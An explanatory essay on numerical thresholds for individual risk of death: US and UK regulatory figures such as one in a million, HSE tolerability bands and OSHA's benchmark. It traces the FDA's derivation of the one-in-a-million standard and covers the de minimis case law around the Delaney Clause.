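# Regulatory thresholds for individual risk of death: one in a million, significant risk and the UK tolerability bands

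## What a risk threshold measures, and how to compare one with another

Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom use numerical risk thresholds to decide which hazards are too small to act on and which are too large to permit. The best-known threshold is one in a million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) applies it to cancer from air pollution, and the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, applies the same figure to industrial hazards. The US figure comes from 1970s food law, and the UK figures come from a 1980s public inquiry into a nuclear power station. EPA counts the risk over a lifetime and HSE counts it over a single year, so the UK figure allows about 70 times as much risk as the US one.

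Both figures concern individual risk, which in this field usually means the added chance that one specified person dies from a given hazard over a stated period. HSE's figure fits that definition, while EPA's is the chance that the person gets cancer, fatal or not. Gas in the home is an everyday example of a hazard. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) put the annual chance of dying from a gas fire, a gas explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning at 1 in 1,510,000, averaged over everyone in Great Britain in the late 1990s. Someone who ran that risk every year for 70 years would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of dying this way.

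A hazard can also be measured by the number of deaths it causes. Britain then had about 57 million people, so a risk of 1 in 1,510,000 meant about 38 deaths a year. That total is a measure of societal risk, which covers both the deaths expected across a population and the chance of a single event that kills many people at once. Individual and societal risk can rank groups differently. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a set of rules on the carcinogen benzene, EPA assessed plants that make ethylbenzene and styrene. About 600 people near them had a lifetime cancer risk of roughly 1 in 100,000, and about 400,000 people had a risk below 1 in a million. EPA expected one cancer every 5,000 years in the smaller group and about one every 300 years in the larger. Nearly all the expected cases were among the people with the smallest individual risk, because there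 were so many of them. A limit on individual risk therefore does not limit total deaths, and both agencies consider the total separately.

### Floors and ceilings

A threshold can be a floor or a ceiling. The regulator treats a risk below the floor, also called a de minimis level, as too trivial to act on, and refuses permission when a risk is above the ceiling. Between the two, it weighs the remaining risk against the cost and difficulty of reducing it.

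HSE sets lower and upper thresholds for the annual risk of death. The lower threshold is 1 in a million for both workers and the public. The upper threshold is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the general public, who bear industrial risks for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE calls risks below the lower threshold "broadly acceptable", those between the two "tolerable" and those above the upper threshold "unacceptable". EPA uses a similar pair in its benzene rule, but for lifetime risk. It tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of no more than about 1 in a million, and it presumes that the person with the highest exposure should bear no more than about 1 in 10,000.

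None of these thresholds is rigid. EPA described its ceiling as a benchmark and kept the right to reject a smaller risk or accept a larger one after looking at the other health evidence. HSE called its figures guidelines "to be interpreted with commonsense". Companies must still take any reasonably practicable precaution against risks below HSE's floor, though HSE does not usually press them to do more.

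The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, treats a 1 in 1,000 risk of death over a 45-year working life as clearly "significant", and it must find a significant risk before it may set a health standard. The figure is closer to a floor than a ceiling, because it marks where the agency has firm grounds to start acting, but it doesn't fit neatly as a floor because OSHA does not regard a risk of that size as trivial.

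### Period, outcome, person and estimate

A figure such as "one in a million" is incomplete without the period it covers, the type of harm and the person it applies to, and the kind of estimate it is based on.

The period is usually a year, a working life or a lifetime, and regulators often leave it out when they quote the number. EPA's *Glossary of Terms* for an earlier national study of air pollution told readers to divide its lifetime risks by 70, the number of years EPA assumes in a life, before comparing them with annual ones. Some risks come from a single event. The consultancy Risktec, working from HSE's data, calculated that 200 scuba dives or 116 hang-glider flights in one year would add up to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. One dive therefore carries a risk of about five in a million, which is five times what the US floor allows from a pollutant over a lifetime.

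Multiplying a small annual risk by the number of years gives a good estimate of the total risk. The exact formula for an annual risk *p* over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which accounts for the fact that a person can die only once. At 1 in a million a year, the two methods give practically the same answer. At 1 in 1,000 a year for 45 years, multiplication gives 4.5% and the exact formula gives 4.4%. Both methods assume that the annual risk stays constant and that nothing else kills the person first, and neither assumption is quite true. A cancer usually appears decades after the exposure that caused it, so a lifetime risk divided by 70 is an average, not the chance of harm in any particular year.

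The thresholds also measure different harms. EPA counts cases of cancer, whether or not the patient survives, while HSE counts deaths. If half of the cancers a pollutant caused were fatal, a 1 in 1 million risk of cancer would be a 1 in 2 million risk of death. EPA's limits are therefore somewhat stricter than they seem when compared with HSE's.

Deaths also differ in how many years of life are lost. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) pointed out that a fatal accident typically shortens the victim's life by about 35 years, and a fatal cancer from radiation by about 15. One way to correct for this is to multiply the cancer risk by 15/35, or about 0.43. Another is to discount the later death at 3% a year, which gives a factor of about 0.55. The ordinary thresholds make no such correction and treat a death at 75 as equal to a death at 35.

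A regulator can estimate the risk to an average person or to someone in the worst position. The latter is called the maximally exposed individual, the real or hypothetical person who receives the highest exposure from a source. EPA imagined somebody who breathes the highest modelled concentration of a pollutant 24 hours a day for 70 years. HSE uses what it calls hypothetical persons. For a nuclear site, its examples were a child who never leaves the nearest house and a person who regularly eats the largest plausible amount of the local food most affected by the plant's discharges.

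Few if any such people exist, but a hypothetical worker with a fixed pattern of exposure is useful in practice. Otherwise, an employer could keep each worker's exposure low by dismissing people and hiring replacements, without making the work any safer.

A risk estimate can change a great deal depending on whose risk is measured. HSE added up the risks of living near a nuclear plant and concluded that most neighbours ran an annual risk of around 1 in a million, while a handful might run a risk about ten times as high, a little over 1 in 100,000. In its national assessment of air pollution for 1996, EPA used the median person in each census tract instead of the most exposed, and noted that some individuals could have much higher or lower exposures.

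Lastly, the number may be a best estimate or an upper-bound estimate, which is set high enough that the true risk is unlikely to exceed it. US cancer figures are mostly upper bounds. EPA explains in the *AirToxScreen Glossary of Terms*, which accompanies its current air pollution study, that the true risk may be lower than its figure and is unlikely to be higher. For some pollutants with good human data, however, EPA has used the most likely value instead.

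The effects of cautious assumptions multiply. If the most exposed person breathes ten times as much of a chemical as the average neighbour, and the upper-bound estimate of its potency is five times the best estimate, the calculated risk is 50 times the best estimate for the average neighbour. HSE acknowledged the objection that limits of this kind can rest on worst cases "bearing little resemblance to reality", and so lead to excessive costs. The defence is that an average would hide the people who bear most of the risk. An upper bound for the most exposed person is a different kind of number from an accident rate, which is the number of actual deaths divided by the whole population.

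### The linear no-threshold model

Many poisons do no harm below a certain dose. A regulator can take the highest exposure at which researchers have seen no ill effect, divide it by a safety factor and call the result a safe limit. The regulator needs no risk threshold, because it assumes the risk below that limit is zero or close to it.

For radiation and many carcinogens, regulators usually use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk is proportional to dose and reaches zero only when the dose is zero. Risk = *k* × dose, where *k* is the potency of the substance. For air pollutants, EPA calls *k* the unit risk estimate. It is the upper-bound lifetime cancer risk from breathing air that contains one microgram of the substance per cubic metre. EPA gives the example of a pollutant with a unit risk of 3 in a million. At one microgram per cubic metre, up to three people in every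 million might develop cancer over their lives. At a tenth of a microgram, the risk is 3 in 10 million. To reduce the risk to 1 in a million, the regulator has to limit the concentration to about a third of a microgram per cubic metre.

Under this model, eliminating risk means eliminating exposure, which is often impossible. Rocks and cosmic rays expose everyone to some radiation, and forest fires release carcinogens. Where a regulator cannot reach zero, a floor gives it a stopping point that it can apply to every substance in the same way. It could instead keep reducing each exposure until the next step costs too much, but then it would have to repeat the cost argument for every trace of every chemical.

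The model is an assumption at the doses where thresholds apply, because scientists cannot measure effects that small. Roughly 400,000 in every million Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives, and no survey could detect one more case. HSE likewise said that even about 1,000 later cancer deaths from a serious nuclear accident would be too few to detect if they were spread across a large population. Scientists therefore estimate low-dose risk by extending a line down from much higher doses. The real risk at the floor is smaller than the estimate, and possibly zero, if the true curve drops faster than the line, but larger if it drops more slowly.

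### The main thresholds on one scale

The table converts the main US and UK figures to a common unit, the number of people who would be harmed each year if 100 million people each faced exactly the stated risk.

| Threshold | As the regulator states it | Conversion | Per 100 million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US floor in food and environmental law | 1 in 1,000,000 over 70 years | 0.000001 ÷ 70 = 0.000000014 a year | 1.4 |
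| UK "broadly acceptable" line | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 0.000001 × 70 = 0.00007, or 7 in 100,000 over 70 years | 100 |
| EPA ceiling for the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 0.0001 ÷ 70 = 0.0000014 a year | 140 |
| OSHA benchmark for significant risk | 1 in 1,000 over 45 years | 0.001 ÷ 45 = 0.000022 a year | 2,200 |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 − 0.9999⁷⁰ = 0.007, or 0.7% over 70 years | 10,000 |
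| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 − 0.999⁴⁵ = 0.044, or 4.4% over 45 years | 100,000 |

The highest figure is about 70,000 times the lowest. EPA's ceiling is nearly equal to HSE's floor, so HSE would barely pursue a risk that EPA would presume to be at the limit of the acceptable. For workers, the UK limit is 45 times the level at which OSHA considers a risk significant.

These gaps overstate the difference in how safe people are. The EPA figures count cancers rather than deaths, and most are upper bounds, so the real number of deaths at a given EPA threshold is probably well below the number in the table. The UK ceilings add little protection. HSE said they "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them and the law requires companies to keep reducing risks that are already under the limit.

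### Current death rates for comparison

The average risk of accidental death at work in Great Britain is now far below the UK limit for workers. HSE (2026) gives a provisional count of 126 workers killed in accidents in the year to March 2026. The rate was 0.37 per 100,000 workers, or 370 on the table's scale, which is nearly four times the "broadly acceptable" line. Agriculture, forestry and fishing had the highest rate of any main sector, at 8.09 per 100,000, about a twelfth of the limit.

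The US rate is higher. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) counted 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. The two countries' figures are not exactly comparable, because the US census includes workers who die in road crashes and the British count mostly leaves them out. Over 45 years, the US rate is about 1.5 in 1,000, so the average American worker's risk of a fatal injury is above the level that OSHA calls significant when a chemical is the cause.

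Roads are more dangerous than most workplaces. TRL (2026), a transport research organisation, gives the final official count for Great Britain in 2025 as 1,538 road deaths. That is 2,300 per 100 million people, based on a population of about 68 million, and is very close to the annual equivalent of OSHA's benchmark. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, put American deaths at 36,640. In a population of about 342 million, that is around 10,700 per 100 million, slightly above the highest risk that HSE would let an industry impose on a member of the public. However, drivers accept some of the risk of driving, and HSE's limit covers risks that other people impose. The chance of dying from any cause is much larger. HSE put it at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, which is 1 million per 100 million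 people.

Accident counts also exclude the slow-developing diseases for which US regulators wrote most of their thresholds. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, according to HSE. That is 17 times the number of workers who died in accidents in 2025/26. Many of those killed by mesothelioma had breathed in asbestos fibres before the 1980s.

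## How US food regulators chose one in a million

The US figure of one in a million began with a decision about how to test beef for a drug. The drug made cattle grow but caused cancer, and federal law allowed farmers to use it only if it left no residue in the meat, so regulators had to decide how small a trace a laboratory test must be able to detect before they could accept a result of "none".

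In 1958 Congress required anyone who wanted to put an additive into food to show first that it was safe. Representative James Delaney of New York, who had led a House inquiry into chemicals in food since 1950, introduced a stricter rule for carcinogens, known as the Delaney Clause. Under this clause, no additive counts as safe if eating it gives people or animals cancer, or if other appropriate tests show that it causes cancer.

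Cooper (1985), who was chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the late 1970s, explained in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that the statute came to contain three Delaney Clauses, covering food additives, colour additives and livestock drugs. Each clause qualifies a general requirement of safety, which the FDA reads as "reasonable certainty of no harm" and has never taken to mean zero risk. The clauses removed the FDA's discretion to accept a small risk from a carcinogen. On their face, they ban a carcinogenic product however small the dose or large the benefit.

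Its supporters defended such a blunt rule on the grounds that scientists could not identify a safe dose of a carcinogen for Congress to write into the law. Arthur Flemming, then Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, testified that nobody could tell "how much or how little of a carcinogen would be required" to cause cancer in a person, quoting a National Cancer Institute report. Joseph Rodricks (2019) highlights this testimony in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, his memoir of working as an FDA scientist in the 1970s.

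### The cattle drug and the missing residue

DES (diethylstilbestrol) is a synthetic oestrogen that makes cattle and sheep grow faster. The FDA gave its history in *Diethylstilbestrol; Withdrawal of Approval of New Animal Drug Applications; Commissioner's Decision* (1979). The agency had approved DES for use in feed in 1954, four years before the Delaney Clause. Congress knew by 1962 that the drug caused cancer in animals, and that year it amended the law to let the FDA approve a carcinogenic drug for livestock on two conditions. The drug must not harm the animals, and inspectors using an FDA-approved test must find "no residue" of it in the meat, milk or eggs.

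In 1963 the FDA approved two tests for DES. One detected oestrogens by their effect on the uterus of a mouse and could detect concentrations as low as 2 parts per billion. The other, paper chromatography, was supposed to distinguish DES from other oestrogens, but only above 10 parts per billion. Farmers could use the drug as long as neither test detected it.

In the early 1970s the US Department of Agriculture gave animals radioactively labelled DES, which its scientists could trace at much lower concentrations than the official tests could. They found residues in edible tissue, all too small for those tests to detect, in one study 120 days after the pellet was implanted. A 100-gram piece of liver containing 2 parts per billion of DES has about 450 trillion molecules of it. Slaughterhouses handled more than 25 million treated cattle in 1975.

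An administrative law judge ruled in 1978 that the Delaney Clause did not apply to DES, because nobody had found any residue with the approved method. Under this ruling, a carcinogen could be legal because the test for it was poor. Rodricks had noticed in 1974 that the cancer risk the FDA allowed also depended on how well chemists could detect each substance, so people might eat more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one.

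A rule that followed the best available instrument had the opposite fault, since it could become too strict as detection improved. The FDA had set its limit for aflatoxin, a carcinogenic mould product found in peanuts, at about the level chemists could detect, which was 30 parts per billion at first and then 20. By 1972 they could detect 2, and Rodricks thought farmers would have lost a very large share of some crops under a limit that low. Cooper summed up the FDA's problem as "How hard do you have to look?" No instrument can prove that a substance is completely absent, so if the FDA demanded such proof, no drug could qualify for the exception that Congress had created.

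### Mantel and Bryan's "virtually safe" dose

The FDA found its answer in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, a statistical paper from the National Cancer Institute (Mantel and Bryan, 1961). The paper followed a food scare shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, when officials found traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller in cranberries and Flemming advised the public not to buy them. His department then asked the institute how to decide what amounts of such substances were safe.

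Mantel and Bryan first showed that an animal experiment without tumours does not prove a chemical safe. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, because a risk of that size would leave all 100 mice free of tumours one time in a hundred. With 1,000 mice, the upper limit is 0.46%. A laboratory would need about 460 million tumour-free mice to confirm directly that a risk is below 1 in 100 million. They argued that demanding absolute safety could therefore backfire, because regulators would in practice accept a tumour-free result in 100 animals.

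They proposed choosing a very small risk in advance and calculating the dose that would produce it. They chose 1 in 100 million as the risk for "virtual safety". The calculation for 100 tumour-free mice goes as follows.

The first step is to find the highest risk, *P*, consistent with the result at 99% confidence. Solving (1 − *P*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.01 gives *P* = 0.045, or 4.5%.

The second step places both risks on a bell curve. The lowest 4.5% of a normal distribution lies at least 1.695 standard deviations below the average, and the lowest 1 in 100 million at least 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917 standard deviations, which statisticians also call probits.

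Finally, Mantel and Bryan assumed that risk falls by one probit for every tenfold cut in dose. The risk had to fall by 3.917 probits, so the virtually safe dose is 1/10^3.917, or about 1/8,300, of the dose the mice received. If 10 of the 100 mice had developed tumours, the upper limit would have been about 19% and the safe dose 1/55,000 of the dose they received.

The slope of one makes the calculation cautious, because it assumes that risk falls by only one probit with each tenfold cut in dose. The fall is typically 10 to 50 probits for ordinary poisons, about 3 for antibiotics and about 2 in some work on viruses. Assuming a slower fall in risk means that a larger cut in dose is needed. Mantel and Bryan said that the slope, the confidence level and the definition of virtual safety were all arbitrary, and that other people might choose differently. They gave no derivation of 1 in 100 million.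 *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens* later made better use of the data from untreated animals but kept the same three values.

The linear no-threshold model assumes that risk is proportional to dose. If the risk at the tested dose is at most 4.5%, dividing that dose by 45,000 (0.045 ÷ 0.000001) reduces the risk to at most 1 in a million. The table shows the number by which each method divides the tested dose. The first Mantel–Bryan column comes from their paper, and the other two columns apply the same arithmetic to a risk of 1 in a million.

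| Mice tested, none with tumours | Upper limit on risk at that dose | Mantel–Bryan, 1 in 100 million | Mantel–Bryan, 1 in a million | Straight line, 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 190,000 | 26,000 | 370,000 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 8,300 | 1,100 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.46% | 1,000 | 140 | 4,600 |

A company that tests more animals gets a higher permitted dose. Mantel and Bryan saw this as an advantage because the regulator would not have to specify the size of the experiment. The table also shows that the choice of curve can matter more than the choice of risk level. Under the Mantel–Bryan method, a risk level 100 times higher raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold. In every row, a straight line to 1 in a million gives a lower permitted dose than the Mantel–Bryan curve to 1 in 100 million.

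To apply this to meat, suppose that the 100 mice ate feed containing 10,000 parts per billion of a drug, and that the same concentration in the human diet carries the same risk. The Mantel–Bryan limit would be 1.2 parts per billion at a risk of 1 in 100 million and 8.7 parts per billion at 1 in a million. The straight-line limit at 1 in a million would be 0.22 parts per billion. A test that detects residues down to 2 parts per billion, like the mouse test for DES, would be sensitive enough only for the limit of 8.7.

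The method is cautious only if the true curve is, on average, at least as steep as the assumed slope. A straight line is shallower, averaging about 0.6 probits for each tenfold cut in dose as risk falls from 4.5% to 1 in 100 million. If cancer risk follows a straight line, the "virtually safe" dose from the 100-mouse experiment could carry a risk of about 1 in 180,000, more than 500 times what Mantel and Bryan intended.

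This possibility became harder to dismiss in the 1970s because scientists had come to think that a mutation in a single cell could start a cancer. If so, a safe threshold was unlikely, and risk might rise in proportion to exposure. An unsigned set of notes, *the origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*, quotes this account from a 2018 history of the period by Kenny Crump, the statistician whose straight-line method EPA adopted.

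### From one in 100 million to one in a million

On 19 July 1973, the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's method in a notice in the Federal Register (1973), the US government's official journal. A residue test would have to be sensitive enough to find the drug at the dose that corresponded to a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million. The FDA called this level "arbitrary but conservative". An unsigned research file, *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, collects the main passages of this notice and the two that followed it.

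The final rule of 22 February 1977 kept the Mantel–Bryan calculation but raised the permitted risk a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. The FDA considered a risk of that size "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, it noted that the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the road figure is an annual risk of death and the FDA's is a lifetime risk of cancer. Converting the road figure to a lifetime risk strengthens the FDA's case, because over 70 years it adds up to about 1 in 58, roughly 17,000 times the risk the agency proposed to disregard. But the comparison supports many other thresholds just as well, since a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 would also have been tiny next to the risk on the roads.

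The FDA gave a fuller defence on 20 March 1979, when it proposed the rule again in revised form. It reported that many people had objected to 1 in 100 million as needlessly strict, and it now agreed that the level was "unduly limiting without substantial compensation in terms of public health". Outsiders had suggested lifetime risks from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA wanted a level that would not significantly increase the risk of cancer but would otherwise "be as high as possible", because Congress had meant some carcinogenic drugs to be available. It admitted that it was "difficult to choose between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000", and said it chose the lower risk, 1 in 1 million, to protect health.

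The United States then had about 220 million people. If a drug gave each of them a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100 million, it would cause about two cancers over their whole lives. At 1 in a million the total would be 220, or about three a year, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be 22,000, or about 310 a year. These are upper limits for a single drug that everybody eats. The FDA's first step is easy to understand, because a limit of 1 in 100 million would have kept useful drugs off the market to prevent at most three cancers a year, but its hesitation over 1 in 10,000 is more surprising.

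The 1979 criterion leaves open how large an increase in risk counts as significant, so it does not produce a particular number, but it does explain the direction of the change. The FDA was looking for the largest risk it could still call negligible, and it had to state that risk as a number. For other chemicals, it had used safety factors to call a dose safe without stating any risk. With carcinogens, the agency wrote, it had "squarely to face the level of risk".

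Rodricks credited Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's general counsel until 1975, with the number. After long discussions with Rodricks and other scientists, Hutt proposed defining a safe dose of a carcinogen as one with a lifetime risk below 1 in a million. He also dropped the word "virtually", and used to say that the FDA did not permit doses that were only virtually safe. In a 1978 paper, Hutt argued that a zero-risk food safety policy was unattainable.

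Rodricks's memoir differs from the official notices on two points. He wrote that he came across Mantel and Bryan's paper in 1974, in a folder lent to him by the head of the FDA's toxicology division, and he presented the method as new to the agency. But the FDA had already proposed it by name in 1973. He also recalled that Hutt tied 1 in a million to a straight-line model, whereas the 1977 rule applied it to the Mantel–Bryan curve. Rodricks was writing more than 40 years later and probably remembered separate changes in the risk level and the model as one. The choice of model matters because, in the 100-mouse example, a risk limit of 1 in a million permits about 40 times as high a dose on the Mantel–Bryan curve as on a straight line.

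### The rule of 1987 and its revision

In June 1979 the FDA Commissioner withdrew approval of DES and revoked the official tests for it as inadequate. Without an approved test, the drug no longer qualified for the exception to the Delaney Clause. The Commissioner also found that its makers had not shown it to be safe.

The general rule took longer because the FDA reopened the nominally final 1977 version in 1979 and again in 1985. Cooper blamed the delays on technical problems and the scheme's demands. Companies would have had to identify each substance that a drug turned into inside the animal, estimate its potency and develop a test for it, which he called "wildly impractical" for most of the products concerned.

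The FDA issued the lasting version of the rule on 31 December 1987. The agency could not conclude that any drug would leave no trace at all, so it gave "no residue" an "operational definition". Meat legally contained no residue if the amount in a person's total diet would not exceed the concentration that gave test animals a maximum lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million. The FDA assumed that the same concentration would not significantly increase the risk for people.

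This went further than the proposals of the 1970s, which used 1 in a million to decide how sensitive a test had to be. The FDA would not have known whether any residue remained below that level. Under the 1987 definition, an inspector could detect a carcinogen in meat and still record "no residue" if the amount was small enough.

The Justice Department rejected that reading in 1995. Its lawyers gave "no residue" its ordinary meaning and concluded that anything an approved test found was a residue, "however insignificant". But they let the FDA keep using 1 in a million to reject tests that were not sensitive enough. The FDA proposed changing its definition accordingly in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) and adopted the change that December.

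The amended rule was still in force in August 2026, appearing in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals* (1987). A company must supply a test that can detect the drug at or below the concentration corresponding to a risk of 1 in a million, and the test must then find none of the drug. The 1 in a million figure again sets how sensitive the test must be, as it did when the FDA first used it.

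Few companies have needed the rule. Between 1987 and 2002, the FDA received applications for carcinogenic livestock drugs in "only a few cases", and it thought companies were worried about how the public would react.

### Kelly's search for the origin

By the time the FDA issued its final rule, other regulators were using one in a million for pesticides, polluted water and toxic waste. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), the toxicology consultant Kathryn Kelly asked where they had got the figure. (The "10-6" stands for 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.) She searched the medical and regulatory databases, then telephoned the White House, EPA and its Science Advisory Board, the FDA, the Department of Agriculture, Oak Ridge National Laboratories, Greenpeace, the Natural Resources Defense Council, two former heads of EPA, and several law firms and congressional offices.

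None of the agencies could cite a source for the figure. One person guessed that it was the chance of being struck by lightning, and another assumed somebody had liked the sound of the phrase. An official at one federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." Most of the databases went back only to the mid-1970s, which may be why they did not lead her to the FDA's first proposal, a 1973 notice. She eventually traced the number to that notice, and from there to Mantel and Bryan. Mantel replied "We just pulled it out of a hat" when asked how he had arrived at 1 in 100 million.

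Kelly concluded that the number was arbitrary, that the public had hardly debated it and that the FDA never meant it to define an acceptable risk. Her survey is good evidence that officials were applying a figure without knowing its origin, but her own account of that origin is less reliable.

Mantel's remark agrees with his own paper, which describes the choice of 1 in 100 million as arbitrary. But the FDA rejected that figure and published its reasons. Those reasons ruled out the strictest proposals but were far from enough to single out 1 in a million, so Rodricks's description of the number as "not a scientific, but rather a policy choice" seems the fairest.

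Kelly wrote that there was "virtually no public debate" about the risk level, and that the FDA received only two comments although it had asked specifically for views on it. But the FDA reported in 1979 that "many comments" had attacked the 1973 figure. Both statements about the comments could be true if Kelly was counting replies to a later notice, after the agency had moved to 1 in a million and its critics had less to complain about. Even so, Kelly's claim about debate is too strong, because the FDA changed the figure by a factor of 100 in response to objections.

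Kelly's last claim matters most for how regulators use the number today. She wrote that the FDA set a level of "essentially zero" risk and specifically said that it was not an acceptable level of residue, and that other agencies then mistook it for the highest risk anyone should have to bear. She compared this to a rule that treats a car as stationary below one mile an hour, and somebody later mistaking that figure for the motorway speed limit.

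In 1979 the FDA called 1 in a million the "acceptable risk level" and wanted that level to be as high as was safe. The number also worked as a limit from the beginning. Under the exception for livestock drugs, the FDA could not accept a larger cancer risk in return for cheaper beef, so it permitted drugs with a risk below that level and banned those above it, with no category in between.

Kelly's complaint is stronger against the agencies that borrowed the number. An official deciding how thoroughly to clean up a waste site can usually weigh the cost of removing more soil against the remaining risk, which the FDA could not do for a drug under the Delaney Clause. That official can reasonably treat a risk of 1 in a million as too small to worry about, but the FDA's reasons for choosing that number do not show that every site above it needs more cleanup.

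## Whether a flat ban leaves room for trivial risks

Congress wrote an exception for livestock drugs into the Delaney Clause, but none for the additives and dyes that people consume directly. To allow a trivial cancer risk from those, an agency had to rely on a general legal principle called *de minimis*, short for a Latin maxim meaning "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

### The power to ignore trifles

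The leading statement of the principle in US regulation comes from *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), a dispute over EPA's rules on industrial air pollution. Judge Harold Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, wrote that an agency can usually exempt something from a statute when regulating it would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". The agency must prove that the matter is trivial, and it cannot use this power merely because a rule costs more than it is worth. If a pollution control would save ten lives at enormous expense, the benefit is not trivial, so the agency may weigh it against the cost only if the statute allows that.

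Leventhal also wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), which applied the principle to food. Monsanto made plastic drinks bottles that contained traces of acrylonitrile, a chemical the FDA suspected of causing cancer. The plastic in the newest bottles contained about 3.3 parts per million. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the liquid inside, but the FDA calculated from older bottles that some must be getting into the liquid, and it banned all the bottles.

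By law, a food additive includes any substance that can reasonably be expected to become a component of food. In theory, any two substances in contact will exchange some molecules, so on a literal reading every food package is a food additive. The court held that Congress had not meant this, and that the FDA could disregard an amount "so negligible as to present no public health or safety concerns" if it gave its reasons. The court sent the case back for the FDA to reconsider, noting that chemists could by then detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredfold improvement.

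The outcomes of later cases have depended on the statute and the facts. In *Ober v. Whitman* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let EPA exempt minor sources of particulate pollution around Phoenix, Arizona, from some Clean Air Act controls. But EPA lost *Waterkeeper v. EPA*, where it had tried to excuse farms from reporting their air pollution. Stender (2018), in *When the Exemption Becomes the Rule*, called that decision a limited victory for supporters of reporting requirements.

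### Two dyes with trivial risks

Cooper traced how the FDA gradually moved after 1979 towards applying the principle to the Delaney Clause itself. In 1980 the agency approved lead acetate, a hair dye ingredient that causes cancer in animals that eat it. Each application put about half a microgram of lead into the body, while a normal person's bloodstream already held at least 35 micrograms. The FDA put the lifetime cancer risk well below one in a million and decided that feeding studies were not an "appropriate" test for something people put on their hair. Two years later it announced that the clause covered an additive as a whole, so a carcinogenic impurity would not trigger the ban unless the additive itself had caused cancer in tests.

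Both decisions avoided a finding that the additive caused cancer. In August 1986 the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, after finding that the dyes themselves caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime risk to users at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said that lifetime risks below one in a million would generally qualify for an exemption.

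The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) the D.C. Circuit struck down both approvals "with some reluctance". The court accepted the risk estimates. It cited industry figures that put the lifetime risk at one in a million for a person who ate one peanut containing the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days, or who spent 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger. The estimated risk from the red dye was a ninth of that, and the risk from the orange dye was about 1/19,000 of it.

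The two dyes were less alike when measured by total cases. If all 240 million or so Americans had faced the estimated risks, the orange dye would have had about a 1 in 80 chance of causing a single cancer in their lifetimes. The red dye would have caused about 27, or one every two to three years. In its 1988 brief to the Supreme Court in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, the Justice Department said that in all likelihood nobody would ever get cancer from either dye. That is plainly right for the orange dye, but it is right for the red dye only if the estimate was far too high, as the department said it was, or if few people used the dye.

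### The court's reading and the case against it

Under the clause for colour additives, a dye "shall be deemed unsafe, and shall not be listed" if the FDA finds it "to induce cancer in man or animal". The court read this as an automatic rule. The FDA could use its judgement in deciding whether a dye caused cancer, but had no discretion to list one that it found did. A neighbouring provision supported this reading, because it told the agency to consider probable exposure and other factors when judging every other kind of danger, which showed that Congress had chosen to withhold that discretion for carcinogens.

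The law's history also supported reading the ban as absolute. In 1960 some scientists asked a House committee to let the government permit a minute amount of a carcinogen if experts thought it probably harmless. The committee refused, saying this would "weaken the present anticancer clause". It also quoted Flemming, the health secretary, who had said he would ask Congress for the power to set safe doses if science ever found a way to do so. The judges could see why Congress might have wanted an absolute rule. The public was frightened of cancer, and legislators thought food colouring had little value beyond "eye appeal".

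The best argument for the approvals was that a strict reading could make people less safe. In the court's example, a manufacturer that cannot use a carcinogenic dye with a lifetime risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to one that is toxic in some other way and carries a risk of 1 in 10 million. The ban would then have doubled the risk, contrary to the law's main purpose. The court called this "a clear loss for safety", but observed that nobody seemed to have raised the problem with Congress, and that legislators might have feared cancer deaths more than other deaths. An agency could use the de minimis principle only to carry out Congress's design, which in this case was a ban.

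The cosmetics industry added that the clause had become unworkable as science advanced. In 1958 scientists knew of four substances that caused cancer in people. By 1978 they knew of 37, and more than 500 that caused it in animals. The industry's list of animal carcinogens included vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, so the same reading of the food clause might outlaw a healthy diet. The judges replied that the food clause was not before them, that the definition of a food additive excluded substances generally recognised as safe, and that Congress could step in if necessary.

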